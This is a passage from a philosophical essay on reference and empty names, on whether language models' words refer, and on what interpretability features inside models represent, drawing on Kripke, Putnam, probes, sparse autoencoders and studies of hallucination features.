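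A similar gap appears in Sainsbury's treatment of names. He describes the meaning of "Pegasus" by saying that, for any x,

"Pegasus" refers to x if and only if x is Pegasus.

It is true that "Pegasus" refers to x if and only if x is Pegasus, because nothing is Pegasus and the name refers to nothing. But for the same reason, it is also true that "Pegasus" refers to x if and only if x is Vulcan. Sainsbury excludes the second statement by putting "It is a matter of meaning alone that" in front of each. The statement about Pegasus is still true, and the one about Vulcan becomes false. As with Tarski's theory of truth, this may describe the name's meaning correctly, but it does not explain what gives the name that meaning. Sainsbury says that a complete account would specify when two representations both represent unicorns.

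### Hob and Nob

Peter Geach raised the problem of shared thoughts in "Intentional Identity" (1967). In his example, people in a village believe a witch is at work. A reporter writes that Hob thinks a witch has blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether she killed Cob's sow. The report could be true even though there are no witches, and "she" implies that Hob and Nob have the same witch in mind. But it is hard to state what the report means. Here are three attempts.

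1. There is a witch whom Hob thinks blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether she killed Cob's sow.
2. Hob thinks that a witch blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether some witch killed Cob's sow.
3. Hob thinks that just one witch blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether the witch who blighted Bob's mare killed Cob's sow.

The first is false, because there are no witches. The second leaves out the connection, since Hob and Nob might have different witches in mind. The third requires Nob to have a thought about Bob's mare, but Nob may never have heard of Bob or the mare. So Russell's method, which replaces "she" with a description, gives the right result only if both men happen to use the same description.

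On Meinong's theory, we can say that there is a non-existent witch and that both men are thinking of her, but if an object's identity depends on its properties, we need to know which properties she has. Hob's witch blights mares, and Nob's may not. If we include everything that each man believes about his witch, they are thinking of different objects. Yet two strangers in distant countries who imagined witches alike in every detail would be thinking of the same object, although neither has any connection with the other. Zalta's theory has the same difficulty if we identify abstract objects by the properties they encode.

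Moltmann looks instead at how acts of reference are connected. Two acts are coordinated if they are meant to refer to the same thing, whether or not they succeed. In her adaptation of Geach's example, Mary and John look at an empty picture frame. Mary imagines that somebody has stolen the painting, and John thinks the thief must have stolen others too. Even if nobody stole it, their thoughts are coordinated because they respond to the same frame. Coordination does not require Mary and John to agree about the thief. However, Moltmann treats coordination as a basic notion, and describing two acts as "meant to refer to the same thing" already attributes content to the thinkers.

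A causal theorist may be able to do better by tracing where the thoughts came from. If Hob and Nob heard the same rumour, their thoughts have a common source and can be about the same witch, even if they disagree about everything she has done. The two strangers' thoughts have no common source, so they are not about the same witch. This extends Kripke's chain, but the chain leads back to a mistake or an invention instead of a baptism. It would also explain how the woman can have separate concepts of wyverns and basilisks, since she got them from different stories.

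It is less clear what should count as a common source. John Couch Adams and Le Verrier independently predicted an unseen planet beyond Uranus. They were thinking of the same planet because Neptune was disturbing the orbit they both studied. Suppose that two astronomers had also independently inferred a planet from the motion of Mercury. It would be natural to say that they had both thought of Vulcan. Their common source would be Mercury's orbit, but neither would have been using "Vulcan" as a name for that orbit or for whatever disturbed it. So even if two thoughts are about the same thing because they share a cause, they need not be about that cause.

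## Whether a language model's words refer

A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text, most of it written by people, to predict what comes next. Suppose a model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". We want to say that this is false, because Gödel proved it, not the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But the sentence is about Peano only if the word "Peano" refers to him. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that if the word refers to nobody, we can't call the sentence false without first supplying our own interpretation, and that the same goes for everything in a biography or scientific summary that a model writes.

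The question here is whether the words a language model produces refer, which is separate from whether the model itself refers to anyone. A name on a photocopied page can refer to Peano even though the photocopier does not refer to anyone.

### Putnam's ant and his talking machine

In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagines an ant crawling across sand and leaving a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and was not trying to draw him. Putnam concludes that the line is not a picture of Churchill, and that it would not refer to him even if it spelled out his name.

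He then imagines that all conscious creatures have always been brains in a vat, wired to a computer that gives them the experiences of ordinary life. The vat and the computer came about by chance, so nobody who had seen a tree designed them. When one of these brains thinks "There is a tree", nothing connects its word "tree" with actual trees. Its word "vat" doesn't refer to actual vats either, so it could not use that word to think truly that it is in a vat.

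Putnam's third case adapts Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence, in which people exchange typed messages with a machine and try to tell it from a human being. His "Turing Test for Reference" uses the same kind of conversation to test whether the machine's words refer as ours do. Putnam denies that passing would show that they do. We go from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and from saying "I am going to buy some apples" to buying them. A machine that only exchanges text does neither, and Putnam calls its conversation "syntactic play".

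1. A system's word refers to apples only if the system has a suitable causal connection with apples.
2. A machine that only exchanges text has no suitable causal connection with apples.
3. So the machine's word "apple" does not refer to apples.

Putnam acknowledged that the machine has some connection to apples, since its programmers have encountered them. He thought this connection too weak for reference, because the same machine could conceivably have existed in a world without apples, and it would go on producing the same sentences about apples if they all disappeared.

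Neither reason is convincing by the standards of Putnam's own earlier work. Oscar1's thoughts and feelings would have been the same if XYZ had filled the lakes, yet his word "water" refers to H2O. And people went on referring to the dodo after the last one died. Putnam could answer that "dodo" is an exception in the speech of people who can recognise plenty of other things, whereas his machine is cut off from everything it talks about. That is a better argument, but it leaves open whether the machine itself must have contact with those things.

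### Inheriting a reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that other people's contact with a thing may be enough for a language model's words to refer to it. In their version of the ant example, ants leave a trail in the sand that spells out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence. It is the only sentence he has read about Peano, and it is false, so his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

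Suppose a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and then produces it. That sentence had a history of use that connected it with Peano. Kripke's chain and Putnam's division of linguistic labour both allow speakers to rely on such a history without knowing it, so the theory Putnam helped to create can be used against his argument about the machine. Mandelkern and Linzen claim that the absence of sensory contact does not settle whether models' words refer, and that we should ask instead whether a model belongs to a speech community. They do not claim to have proved that the words refer.

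They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only link with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He is almost as isolated as Putnam's machine, but most people would probably say that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case is good evidence that reference doesn't require sensory contact with things in general. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and our judgement may depend on that as much as on the history of the name.

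Baggio and Murphy ask about a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. They intend the case as a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen, but an externalist can accept that this model's words would refer to nothing, even if it wrote exactly what an ordinary model writes, because the trails had no history of use. Similarly, in the Twin Earth thought experiment, two speakers who are alike internally refer to different substances when they say "water", because their surroundings differ.

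Baggio and Murphy's complaint about scope is harder to answer. Externalists tend to discuss names and natural kinds, but language also contains words such as "democracy", "here" and "us". "Here" refers to a different place depending on who says it and where, so no chain of earlier uses can supply its referent, and it is unclear where a language model is. This limits which referents models can inherit from earlier uses, though it doesn't affect a name like "Peano". Baggio and Murphy also object that models process fragments of text that need not be words. For example, the software that prepared text for GPT-4 split "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This objection seems less serious, since a photocopier responds only to patches of ink and its copies still contain words.

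### Whether a speaker must intend to keep the reference

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that Mandelkern and Linzen omit Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to keep a name's reference. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to his pet aardvark has not continued the chain of use that links the name to Napoleon. For Ostertag, this intention is part of what makes a name refer at every link, so a history of use is not enough by itself.

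Mandelkern and Linzen had already distinguished two versions of the condition. The demanding version requires a speaker to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs. Luke's case shows that this is wrong, because he would then be referring to Gödel. The lighter version requires only that a speaker intend, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the word refer to whatever it refers to in his community. Small children seem to meet this condition and ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do.

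*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words need the right kind of intentions behind them to have meaning, that models cannot plausibly have such intentions, and that deference to a community cannot take their place. Baggio and Murphy agree that models lack communicative intentions, and add that strictly speaking it is people who refer, not words. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states like ours but argues that the names they use still refer, because training preserves the reference those names had in the training text. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, distinguishes meaning that comes from a speaker's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language the speaker uses. She thinks that human speech has both kinds and a model's output has only the second.

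Kripke's condition, that a speaker must intend to keep a name's existing reference, separates a speaker who carries on with an old name from one who starts a new use of it. Training may partly keep a model to the old use without any intention. Whenever the model's prediction differs from what a person actually wrote, training adjusts the model towards the person's choice, so a model that mostly used "Napoleon" for an aardvark would predict poorly. Nor does the intention guarantee that a name keeps its reference, since Marco Polo presumably had it and "Madagascar" still changed its reference. If the condition matters only because it keeps later uses in line with earlier ones, training looks like a fair substitute. But someone who thinks that referring is something people do with words will say that training reproduces the results of the intention and not the reference, and more facts about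 training would not resolve that disagreement.

Ostertag's second argument is a form of the qua problem. Water contains oxygen, so the history of the word "water" involves oxygen as much as H2O and cannot explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Appealing to experts does not help much, since chemists also use "water" for what comes out of the tap, and what they count as water in the laboratory varies with the experiment.

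This is a good reason to deny that history alone fixes reference, but it is a weaker objection to inheritance. Whatever makes the word "water" refer to H2O did so before any model learned from our texts. Luke does not have to solve the qua problem for himself, and perhaps a model doesn't either. The model needs only a link that passes the reference on, so Ostertag's first argument matters more than his second.

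Some philosophers prefer not to rely on Kripke's chains of communication. Mitchell Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. Koch describes Green's alternative as inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do in speaking, and defends the Kripkean approach against it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's names are not links in human chains, but that its sentences can still be true or false.

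### Copies and new sentences

If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the names on the accidental copy still refer. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this case to examine the view that a language model is a device for transmitting what people have written, like a library or a printing press. They call an author's original writing "basic" in its meaning and a copy's meaning "derivative". By definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. (On Grice's account, even the author's written words get their meaning from the author's thoughts, so "basic" here does not mean underived.)

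Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so they cannot simply be copying. Lederman and Mahowald approach this through simpler programs. An n-gram model chooses each word w with a probability that depends only on the n − 1 words before it,

P(wₖ | wₖ₋ₙ₊₁, …, wₖ₋₁).

When n is 1, the program doesn't use the earlier words and picks each word at random, in proportion to how common it is. When n is 1,000, it mostly copies long passages.

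| System | How it produces a sentence | Do the words refer? | Is the sentence meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind or ants | By chance | No | No |
| Photocopier | Copies all of it | Yes | Yes |
| n-gram model, n = 1 | Copies single words at random | Yes | No, even if it looks like a sentence |
| n-gram model, n = 2 | Chooses each word by the one before it | Yes | Probably not, if it is long |
| Name-swapper | Replaces the names in a human sentence with other names | Yes | Yes |
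| Large language model | Combines words in new ways that make sense | Yes | Yes |

The name-swapping program might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original. Grammar alone would not make it meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that a language model transmits intelligibility. It produces text that makes sense because it learned from text that makes sense, and it would presumably produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

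This account doesn't require the model to have any intention. Its weak point is the idea that the model copies words. Many thousands of occurrences of "Shakespeare" have each slightly changed the numbers that determine a large model's output, and the model doesn't look up any particular one. The occurrences of a name like "Smith" referred to many different people. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave some of its words without a definite referent. They note that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

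### Names that a model makes up

A name that a model has just invented can't inherit its reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety, grew increasingly paranoid and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though probably nobody had used it for him before.

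One could treat "Marion Starlight" like "Jack the Ripper", a name introduced by a description. The words in the description, such as "French Revolution", would inherit their reference in the usual way. Robespierre fits the description best, but other people fit parts of it. The model credited Marion Starlight with a famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, and the best-known such pamphlet was by the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution. Two other members of the Committee, Saint-Just and Couthon, died on the same day as Robespierre. So it isn't obvious that the model had settled on Robespierre when it first wrote the name. One could test this by stopping the text after the first sentence or two and generating the rest many times. If some versions described Saint-Just, the name would have had no definite referent at that point.

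In Lederman and Mahowald's second case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Because the picture is new, no human text can have referred to it. The case also avoids Putnam's objection about causal contact, because the model produced the picture and receives it again as input text. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that a model could do this and asked what would follow, without testing how reliably models can.

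If the new names refer and the model has no intentions, their reference must come from someone else's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources.

1. The people who rated the model's answers during training. But a model that had never received such ratings could probably do the task too.
2. The people who built the model. A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers meant its readings to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team builds a model for conversation and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the names referred in one case and not in the other.
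3. The user, who may intend the name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a random process might have produced the same prompt.
4. The reader. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a view of this sort in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Lederman and Mahowald find it the most promising of the four, but a reader can understand a sentence written by the wind just as easily, and that sentence means nothing.

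These objections rest on judgements about cases that hardly anyone had considered before, and the one about random prompts is not very persuasive. Someone who compares models with printing presses could reply that a new name refers when a user asked for it but not when the prompt was an accident. Reference would then depend on something outside the model, which an externalist should not find strange.

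Lederman and Mahowald prefer to say that the novel names are evidence that models have intentions. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. We can predict how the model will answer further questions about Marion Starlight if we suppose that it intends the name to stand for Robespierre. The names can be evidence of intentions even for a reader who is unsure about interpretationism. Suppose she gives it a 30% chance of being true. She thinks the names raise the probability that models have intentions from 40% to 80% if it is true, and leave it at 10% if it is false. Her overall probability then rises from 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19% to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%.

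If models do have intentions, they might also meet Kripke's condition, and "Peano" would be no harder to explain than "Marion Starlight". But this depends on interpretationism. Describing a system as if it had goals can be useful, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate question whether that usefulness justifies attributing real intentions to the system.

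### Which premises are empirical

Putnam's first premise, that a system needs its own causal contact with what it talks about, is philosophical, and so is Kripke's condition on intentions. Other premises can be investigated empirically. Researchers who control a model's training text can check whether an invented name occurs in it, or train a model on gibberish and see what it writes. The amount of training text that came from earlier models also matters, because if reference requires an intention and models have none, that text has no reference for a new model to inherit.

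Putnam's second premise describes a machine that only exchanges text, but many current systems do more. His machine lacked any connection from apples to words or from words to apples. A model that reports three apples when given a photograph of a bowl has the first connection, and one that directs a robot's arm to pick up an apple has the second. A model that searches the web would also change what it said if apples disappeared, though it would rely on other people's text to do so. By Putnam's 1981 standards, there is a reasonable case that "apple" refers when such systems use it. Cameras and robots make less difference to whether "Aristotle" refers, because models, like people, still depend on how others use the name.

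Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, deny that cameras or robot bodies are necessary or sufficient for a model's words to refer. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels, which is the distality problem again. Attaching a language model to a robot does not make its words refer merely because another part of the system moves. Like teleosemanticists, they think reference depends on whether training selected the model's internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. In 2023, according to Lederman and Mahowald, Coelho Mollo and Millière thought only human feedback was likely to do this. They now suggest that learning to predict text may also do it in some domains.

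Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition is partly empirical, but successful performance does not show that it is met. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, point out that a robot that obeys "Pick up the red mug" may be relying on an incidental cue, or may fail when familiar words occur in a new combination. They tested a simple program that moves around a grid. It interpreted each of six basic symbols accurately but failed on a combination they had withheld, even though applying the stated rule to its own interpretations of the parts would have given the right answer. They also found evidence that a particular mechanism inside the program contributed to its success, but they could not show that training had kept the mechanism because of that contribution, as the condition requires. Showing this would require evidence from the program's training as well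 as its present behaviour.

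## What a model's internal features are of

A language model's words may inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text, but nobody has ever used the numbers inside the model to talk about anything. Yet researchers who study how trained models work often say that a pattern of internal activity, which they call a feature, represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the past tense or the position of a city. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use "feature" for the property that the pattern represents, so the word covers both a vehicle (the pattern) and its content (the property). We can ask what a feature is of when the word means the vehicle.

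### How researchers find a feature

Each layer of a language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, its activation vector. We can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a feature is usually a direction in that space. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways to find features. Researchers can compare the model's activity on inputs chosen for their connection with a concept. They can look for a change to the activity that makes the outputs express the concept more strongly. Or they can use an algorithm to pick out directions, and afterwards work out what these correspond to.

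Probes use the first method. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that the subject of a sentence is plural. She runs the model on many sentences, records an activation vector h for each, and labels each sentence by hand. A simple probe then estimates the probability that the subject is plural as

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + a)),

where w is a list of weights and a is a number. Training adjusts w and a to fit the labels, and the researcher tests the result on new sentences. If the probe does well, w gives the direction she was looking for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes as its main example Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves. Probes could work out from its activity which discs were on which squares, although the model had never received a picture of the board.

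A probe can find only a property that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder, which uses the third method, needs no labels. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), and x̂ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training adjusts E, b, D and c to make

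‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy and the second penalises having too much active at once. Column i of D is the direction for feature i. (The columns must keep a fixed length, or the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and stretching D.) One autoencoder for Google's small model Gemma-2 2B finds about 16,000 features in vectors of 2,304 numbers.

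### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

An autoencoder's features have no names, so researchers usually label one by collecting the passages in which it is most active and asking another language model what the passages have in common. This label describes what activates the feature. Researchers can also label a feature by its effects, by amplifying it and seeing which words the model being studied becomes more likely to produce.

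A label based on the inputs that activate a feature can be quite different from one based on the feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but makes words about war more likely. Together, the two labels suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

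They tested both kinds of label on about 12,000 features in four models. For the first test, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the second test, they amplified the feature while the model containing it wrote text, and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model acting as judge then chose which of the three sets of text matched the label, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

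Labels from inputs did better on the first test. For neurons in one version of Llama, 86% of them passed, compared with 71% and 74% for two kinds of label from effects. Labels from effects did better on the second test. For autoencoder features in Gemma-2, 57% and 55% of the two kinds passed, compared with 49% of labels from inputs. Using both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results. Many labels still failed, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues admit that the second test is noisy.

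They also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the label based on effects was a more general version of the other, and for another 23, the two labels described different but compatible aspects. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. They compared only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

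Labeling a feature by the inputs that activate it treats the feature as a causal theory treats a concept, while labeling it by its effects is closer to Millikan's emphasis on how a consumer uses a signal. Neither kind of label gives the feature's content. If a label covers everything that activates a feature, the feature can never misrepresent anything, which is the disjunction problem again. Labels based on effects have a similar weakness, because a feature that makes the word "war" more likely might represent trade disputes, which people often call wars.

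Some features are "dead", meaning that no text in the researchers' collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues labeled dead features by their effects on the model's output, then used the labels to write new inputs. These inputs activated 62% of the dead features in one part of Gemma-2 and 9% in another. A dead feature is different from an empty concept such as that of a unicorn, which refers to nothing real but is often activated by stories.

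### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the property. She takes the criteria from philosophers such as Shea and describes an experiment for each.

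A successful probe shows that the first criterion is met. Let Z be the property and H(Z) our uncertainty about it, measured in bits. The information that the activity h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know h. A probe's expected loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the truth, cannot be smaller than H(Z | h). So if half the sentences have plural subjects, which makes H(Z) one bit, and the probe's expected loss is 0.3 bits, the activity carries at least 0.7 bits. An unsuccessful probe proves much less, because a better one might succeed.

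To test the second criterion, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the system does worse. Harding's example is BERT, an early language model, filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave", perhaps because it represents whether each noun is singular or plural. The researcher changes BERT's internal activity so that probes predict this with less certainty. For example, the probability a probe gives to "singular" might drop from 90% to 50%, which raises its uncertainty from 0.47 bits to one bit. If BERT then rates "wave" about as likely as "waves", it seems to have been using the information.

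But the same change might have scrambled information about which noun is the subject, which would also spoil the answer. Harding therefore requires that probes for every other property give almost the same predictions as before. The change must also affect every successful probe that plausibly resembles the way later layers use the activity, and she leaves open which probes those are. Real experiments can only approximate these conditions.

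The third test is to correct the activity and see whether the output improves. Suppose BERT had chosen "wave". The researcher shifts the activity until the probes predict a singular subject, without changing anything else. If BERT now chooses "waves", the original activity misrepresented the subject as plural. Otherwise, the mistake had another cause.

Harding's test improves on labelling because it distinguishes an error from an unusual cause, but it relies on a task that the researcher has chosen. Suppose a feature is active on descriptions of dogs and foxes. If the model's task is to tell dogs from other animals, correcting the feature's activity for a fox will improve the model's answers, so the feature was wrong. If the task is only to tell the dog family from the cat family, the same correction won't improve the answers. The test can therefore solve the disjunction problem only after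 somebody has said what counts as doing the task well.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts something close to the first two criteria but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. That may be a fair point about how to recognise a representation, since a state could carry information and guide behaviour without anyone having caught it in an error. But a theory of content still has to allow for error. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Use and usability* with someone wearing prism glasses, which flip the image that enters the eyes. At first the person reaches left for things on the right. Yet the activity in their visual system carries as much information about where things are as it would without the glasses, so if representing were just carrying information, that activity would not misrepresent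 anything.

### Maps of places inside a model

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activity as it processed the place's name. The activity was arranged rather like a map. Other researchers found that activity for colour words partly matched the similarities between the colours. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether such a match could enable a model that only processes text to represent real places and colours.

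His opponents are Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who compared such a model in 2020 to an octopus tapping an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which and can eventually impersonate one of the islanders, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with one. This argument would be strong if only causal contact could give content, but on Shea's theory a structural correspondence, like the one between a rat's place cells and a maze, can give content too.

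Williams agrees with Shea that a match is not enough. The match could be a coincidence or a side effect of how people write. Texts that mention Paris tend to mention Lyon more than Lima, so a model that had learned only which words occur together might contain something like a map without using it as one. He therefore requires that the system exploit the match, and he divides this requirement into two conditions.

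The first, causal sensitivity, is that the relations among the internal states affect what the system does next. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found some evidence for this in models answering questions about capitals. The models added a particular vector to the activity for a country, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the activity for China favoured "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams goes beyond this evidence in suggesting that the model works out the vector by comparing "France" with "Paris", but if he is right, the relations between points affect the output.

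The second condition, success relevance, is that the system succeeds because its internal structure matches the external one. This depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write. Williams thinks that training settles which task a model has, just as an animal's history settles what its behaviour is for. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text whether or not it is true. Only a second stage, in which people rate the model's answers partly for honesty and helpfulness, selects answers because of what they mean.

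Even so, a model that has been through only the first stage might represent real geography as a step towards predicting what people write about it. Williams proposes testing this by altering the internal map to match the real one more closely, separately altering it to match the statistics of the text, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. The test works only if real geography and the text statistics differ, which they probably do. For instance, people may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

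Yida Chen and colleagues ran part of this experiment in 2023. They pushed the activity for a city's name away from the position that a probe associated with the city's real coordinates, and the models became much worse at identifying the city's country. Pushing it closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that they did not try the alternative map based on text. They also scored the answers for truth, but he thinks they should have scored them for probability, because the models had been through only the first stage of training.

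His argument shows that reading only text does not rule out representing places. It is less convincing about the second stage, because the people who rate answers reward what they believe or like, and those who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". The training signal is closer to their approval than to the truth, which is another form of the distality problem. Training on tasks whose results a program can check, such as by running a model's code, relies less on opinion, but it concerns code and not cities. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed, and does not directly represent the world. That could be true of the whole model even if some features inside it are of places.

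### Features for known and unknown names

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a case where a feature seems to make a mistake. The paper studies the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku using a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it replied that it could find no record of him.

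The researchers traced the difference to a few groups of features. One group makes the model decline to answer, and is active by default when the model responds to a user. A familiar name activates features that the researchers associated with known entities and known answers, and these suppress the first group. "Michael Batkin" instead activated features for unknown names. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features or suppressed the unknown-name features, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin played chess.

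Something similar can happen without an intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. A plausible explanation is that his name was familiar enough to activate the known-answer features, although the model could not recall any of his papers. Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) report a related result in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and could steer the model along them to make it refuse questions about things it recognised. The preprint says that the findings suggest these directions are a kind of self-knowledge, and the conference version, *Do I Know This Entity?*, says that the findings show it.

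The interventions show that the known-name features affect the answer, but not what those features represent. There are at least three possibilities, and the table shows when an active feature would be wrong under each. It includes Sherlock Holmes on the assumption that his name would also activate the feature.

| The feature is active for | If it means "this is a real person" | If it means "this name is familiar" | If it means "the answer is available" |
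|---|---|---|---|
| An invented name | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Holmes, when a user asks where he lived | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| Karpathy, when a user asks for one of his papers | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |

The invented name is the least informative case because the feature is wrong on every reading. Karpathy's name is more useful, because the feature was wrong about him if it means that the answer is available, but right if it means only that his name is familiar. In the second case, the error was in later parts of the model, which treated familiarity as a reason to answer. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, in which a state carries the right information but the rest of the system uses it badly. To test the readings, one could compare names that are common in the training text but about which the model can recall very little with rare names about which it can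 recall a good deal. If the feature's activity followed recall rather than frequency, the third reading would be more likely.

The case also shows that error and emptiness are different. Assuming that nobody relevant is called "Michael Batkin", the name is empty whether the model declines to answer or says that he plays chess, but only the chess answer is an error. The model also makes an error about Karpathy, but his name is not empty. The known-name feature is not empty in either case, since it applies correctly to Michael Jordan and thousands of others, as the walker's concept of a dog applies to real dogs. Whatever the model forms in response to the name "Batkin" is more like Le Verrier's concept of Vulcan, and so is its answer about chess, which is not about anyone.

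### Features and propositions

David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that we could not learn what a system thinks from a list of its active features. A feature corresponds at best to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a concept is not true or false by itself. We usually explain people by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the bridge is closed or hoping that it will open. The features for the bridge and for being closed might both be active in a model that was processing either of these thoughts or the question of whether the bridge is closed.

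Chalmers therefore proposes the goal of "thought logging", which means recording a system's relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He examines probes, sparse autoencoders and the reasoning that models write out before answering, and finds that each has limitations for this purpose. A probe can test for a particular proposition, but somebody has to choose the proposition first. An autoencoder does not need that choice, but it outputs a list of features without showing how they fit together. The features for "dog", "man" and "bite" would be the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog.

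This matters for error because a feature can be wrong only if its activity amounts to a claim about something. A dog feature that is active while a model processes "That animal is not a dog" is not in error, and a unicorn feature that is active during a story about unicorns does not misrepresent which animals exist. We can treat activity in the known-name features as a claim because it has a specific effect, which is to stop the model from declining to answer. Most features have no effect that would let us do the same. Chalmers can still accept that they are of something, since concepts have content too. But researchers who report that a feature misrepresents its input should be able to say what it represents the input as being.

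### Training and the researcher's purpose

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that finding similar internal structures in two models does not tell us what either model's activity represents. Researchers measure this similarity by giving both models the same inputs and checking whether inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Two models that always confused foxes with dogs could therefore match perfectly. Landau and Keren are responding to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, the internal structures of large models become more alike as the models improve, because all of them are approaching the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren also cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that chance similarities become more common as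 models grow. When Gröger and colleagues allowed for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained.

Huh and colleagues linked their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view of science that Laudan attacked, and the hypothesis has a similar weakness. The ether theorists Laudan discussed agreed about a great deal, but their agreement did not show that the ether existed.

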